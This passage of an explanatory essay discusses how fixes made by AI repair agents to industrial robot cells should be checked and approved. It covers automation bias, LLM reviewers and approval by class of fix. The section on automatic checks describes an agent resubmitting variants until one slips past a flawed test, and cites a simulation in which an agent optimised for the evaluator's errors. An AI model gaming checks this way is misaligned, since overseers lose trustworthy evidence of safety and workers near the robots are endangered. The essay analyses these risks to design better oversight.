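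*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends attaching validity conditions to each change that a robot keeps. These conditions cover the inputs the change needs, what its commands mean, its physical range, the software it depends on and the evidence from when it last worked. For the lowered threshold, they would include four cups, cartons of no more than 6.7 kg and braking of no more than 10 m/s². The 12 kg cell could then reject the fix on weight alone. But the agent was only trying to clear an alarm, so it would not record the carton weight unless an engineer had made that a required field.

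Companies often release new software to a few machines first, and to the rest if nothing goes wrong. This would catch a pick program that crashes, but it is much less likely to catch a hazard that appears only when a person walks into the cell during a lift. After the wider release, a thousand cells could have the same flaw.

Sharing also improves safety, because a problem in one cell can suspend the fix in all the others. Zhou and colleagues describe a system called KnowBody that does something similar within a single robot. When its estimates of the robot's body change, it suspends the rules that depend on those estimates until the rules pass validation again.

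### How well reviewers catch mistakes

Language models can help people think of what might go wrong. In a May 2026 study, Sartaj and colleagues gave 16 practitioners from four robot projects 40 minutes with a tool for finding uncertainties in a robot's design. The tool gives the robot's requirements to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answers questions about them. The user can then score an answer, supply an example or pick a category to have the model try again. On a five-point scale, the practitioners rated the tool's usefulness 3.75 on average. They rated the model's answers 3.56, partly because it sometimes produced a new answer instead of improving the old one. These ratings are opinions after a short trial and don't show how many real hazards the tool found or missed.

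In an earlier study from the same group, *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models*, Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues (2025) showed eight practitioners the answers of ten language models. The practitioners agreed with 63% to 88% of the answers, depending on the robot and the model, and some of the uncertainties were new to them. But those who worked only on development could not judge problems that arise in operation, and those who worked only on operation could not judge development problems, so they disagreed or stayed neutral. A shift supervisor who has to approve a speed increase is in a similar position, because they know the line well but may not know the calculation behind the protective field.

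Yu and colleagues tested language models as reviewers of safety cases and similar arguments. Four models produced 960 reviews of four cases under several instructions and criteria. The reviews identified some real gaps. In the safety case for an infusion pump, DeepSeek-R1 flagged the claim about preventing overinfusion as unsupported. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly flagged the same claim, but it also flagged a claim that did have evidence. The reviews also criticized supporting documents that the models had not been given.

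The four models' ratings agreed about as often as they would by chance, so a panel of them would have been a weak safeguard. These models are old, and newer ones may well do better. Human experts can disagree too. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) cites work in which two safety experts agreed little on the quality of objections that a language model had written to a safety case.

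People also tend to accept what a machine recommends, which psychologists call *automation bias*. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's rating beside them. The rating was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When it was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

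Other experiments found a much smaller effect. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials, and military cadets did so in 3.9%. Effort seems to be part of the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports mixed evidence on time pressure, so it is unclear whether a stopped production line would make people less careful.

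None of these people were approving robot repairs, so their error rates can't be applied to that task. But the conditions for careful review are poor if approving a fix takes one click and rejecting it takes a calculation.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises findings that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see it. Explanations can make them rely on it more, unless checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. For the speed fix, the approval screen could first ask the engineer for the highest speed that the field allows, then show the agent's proposal. It should also show the required 1.998 m next to the available 2.0 m, because comparing two numbers takes less effort than checking a paragraph of reasons.

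### Who may approve a fix?

The most cautious position requires a person to approve every fix. Saifoulline (2026) writes in *Before The Robot Arrives* that a useful factory agent "doesn't approve automation" but helps engineers discover problems before installation. The same principle would keep repair agents from approving their own work. A person can notice things that no model of the cell includes, such as visitors in the aisle, and is clearly accountable for the decision.

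Approving every fix is difficult because there are so many. A thousand cells with 18 fixes each a month would need 18,000 approvals. At five minutes each, these would take 1,500 hours, or the full-time work of about nine engineers. Reviewers would probably spend only a few seconds on each one once most proposals had turned out to be fine. A reviewer who compared each speed increase with the one before it would have approved all ten.

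At the other extreme, an automatic check could approve everything. It is quick and consistent, and for a well-defined calculation like the separation distance it is more dependable than a tired supervisor. But an agent can keep submitting variants until one passes. If a test wrongly passes 5% of bad fixes, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 bad variants gets through is 64%. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a simulation study of 123 rounds of changes that kept passing their tests, although the robot never managed the target task. One cause was that the agent had optimised for the evaluator's errors.

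Checks that rely on judging a scene are weaker still. The same survey reports a test of 13 vision-language models on 2,197 robot attempts. The best model recognised success with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and no model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact. Zhou and colleagues argue that if an agent may also revise the check, the revision has to be judged from outside the system.

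Between these extremes, engineers can approve classes of fixes in advance, so that a person decides only on fixes outside them. Abeywickrama and colleagues favour this kind of division, with automation handling low-impact claims and people handling high-stakes ones. An automatic check only has to confirm that a fix belongs to an approved class. The engineer makes one careful decision for each class, with time to do the calculation, instead of the hundreds of hurried decisions that the cautious position requires.

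The engineer's definition of a class then determines which changes it admits. "Speed changes of up to 3%" admits all ten increases, though it seems sensible, while "any speed at which the required distance, calculated from measured stopping times, stays below 2.0 m" admits only one. Production managers will also want to widen the classes, which can happen in small steps just as speed increases can. A safety engineer should therefore compare each extension with the original assessment before deciding whether to allow it.

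For the carton cell, approval by class looks like the best of the three options. It can cover swapping a cup for an identical one, provided that the robot repeats the braking test, and a pick program with two attempts, as long as no more than 35% of attempts miss. The heavier gripper needs a person to measure the new stopping time. The agent cannot shrink the field or lower the vacuum threshold, because EU law forbids both changes regardless of who approves them. A single 3% speed increase passes the calculation, but one extra millisecond of stopping time would use up its 2 mm margin, so a sensible engineer would leave it out.
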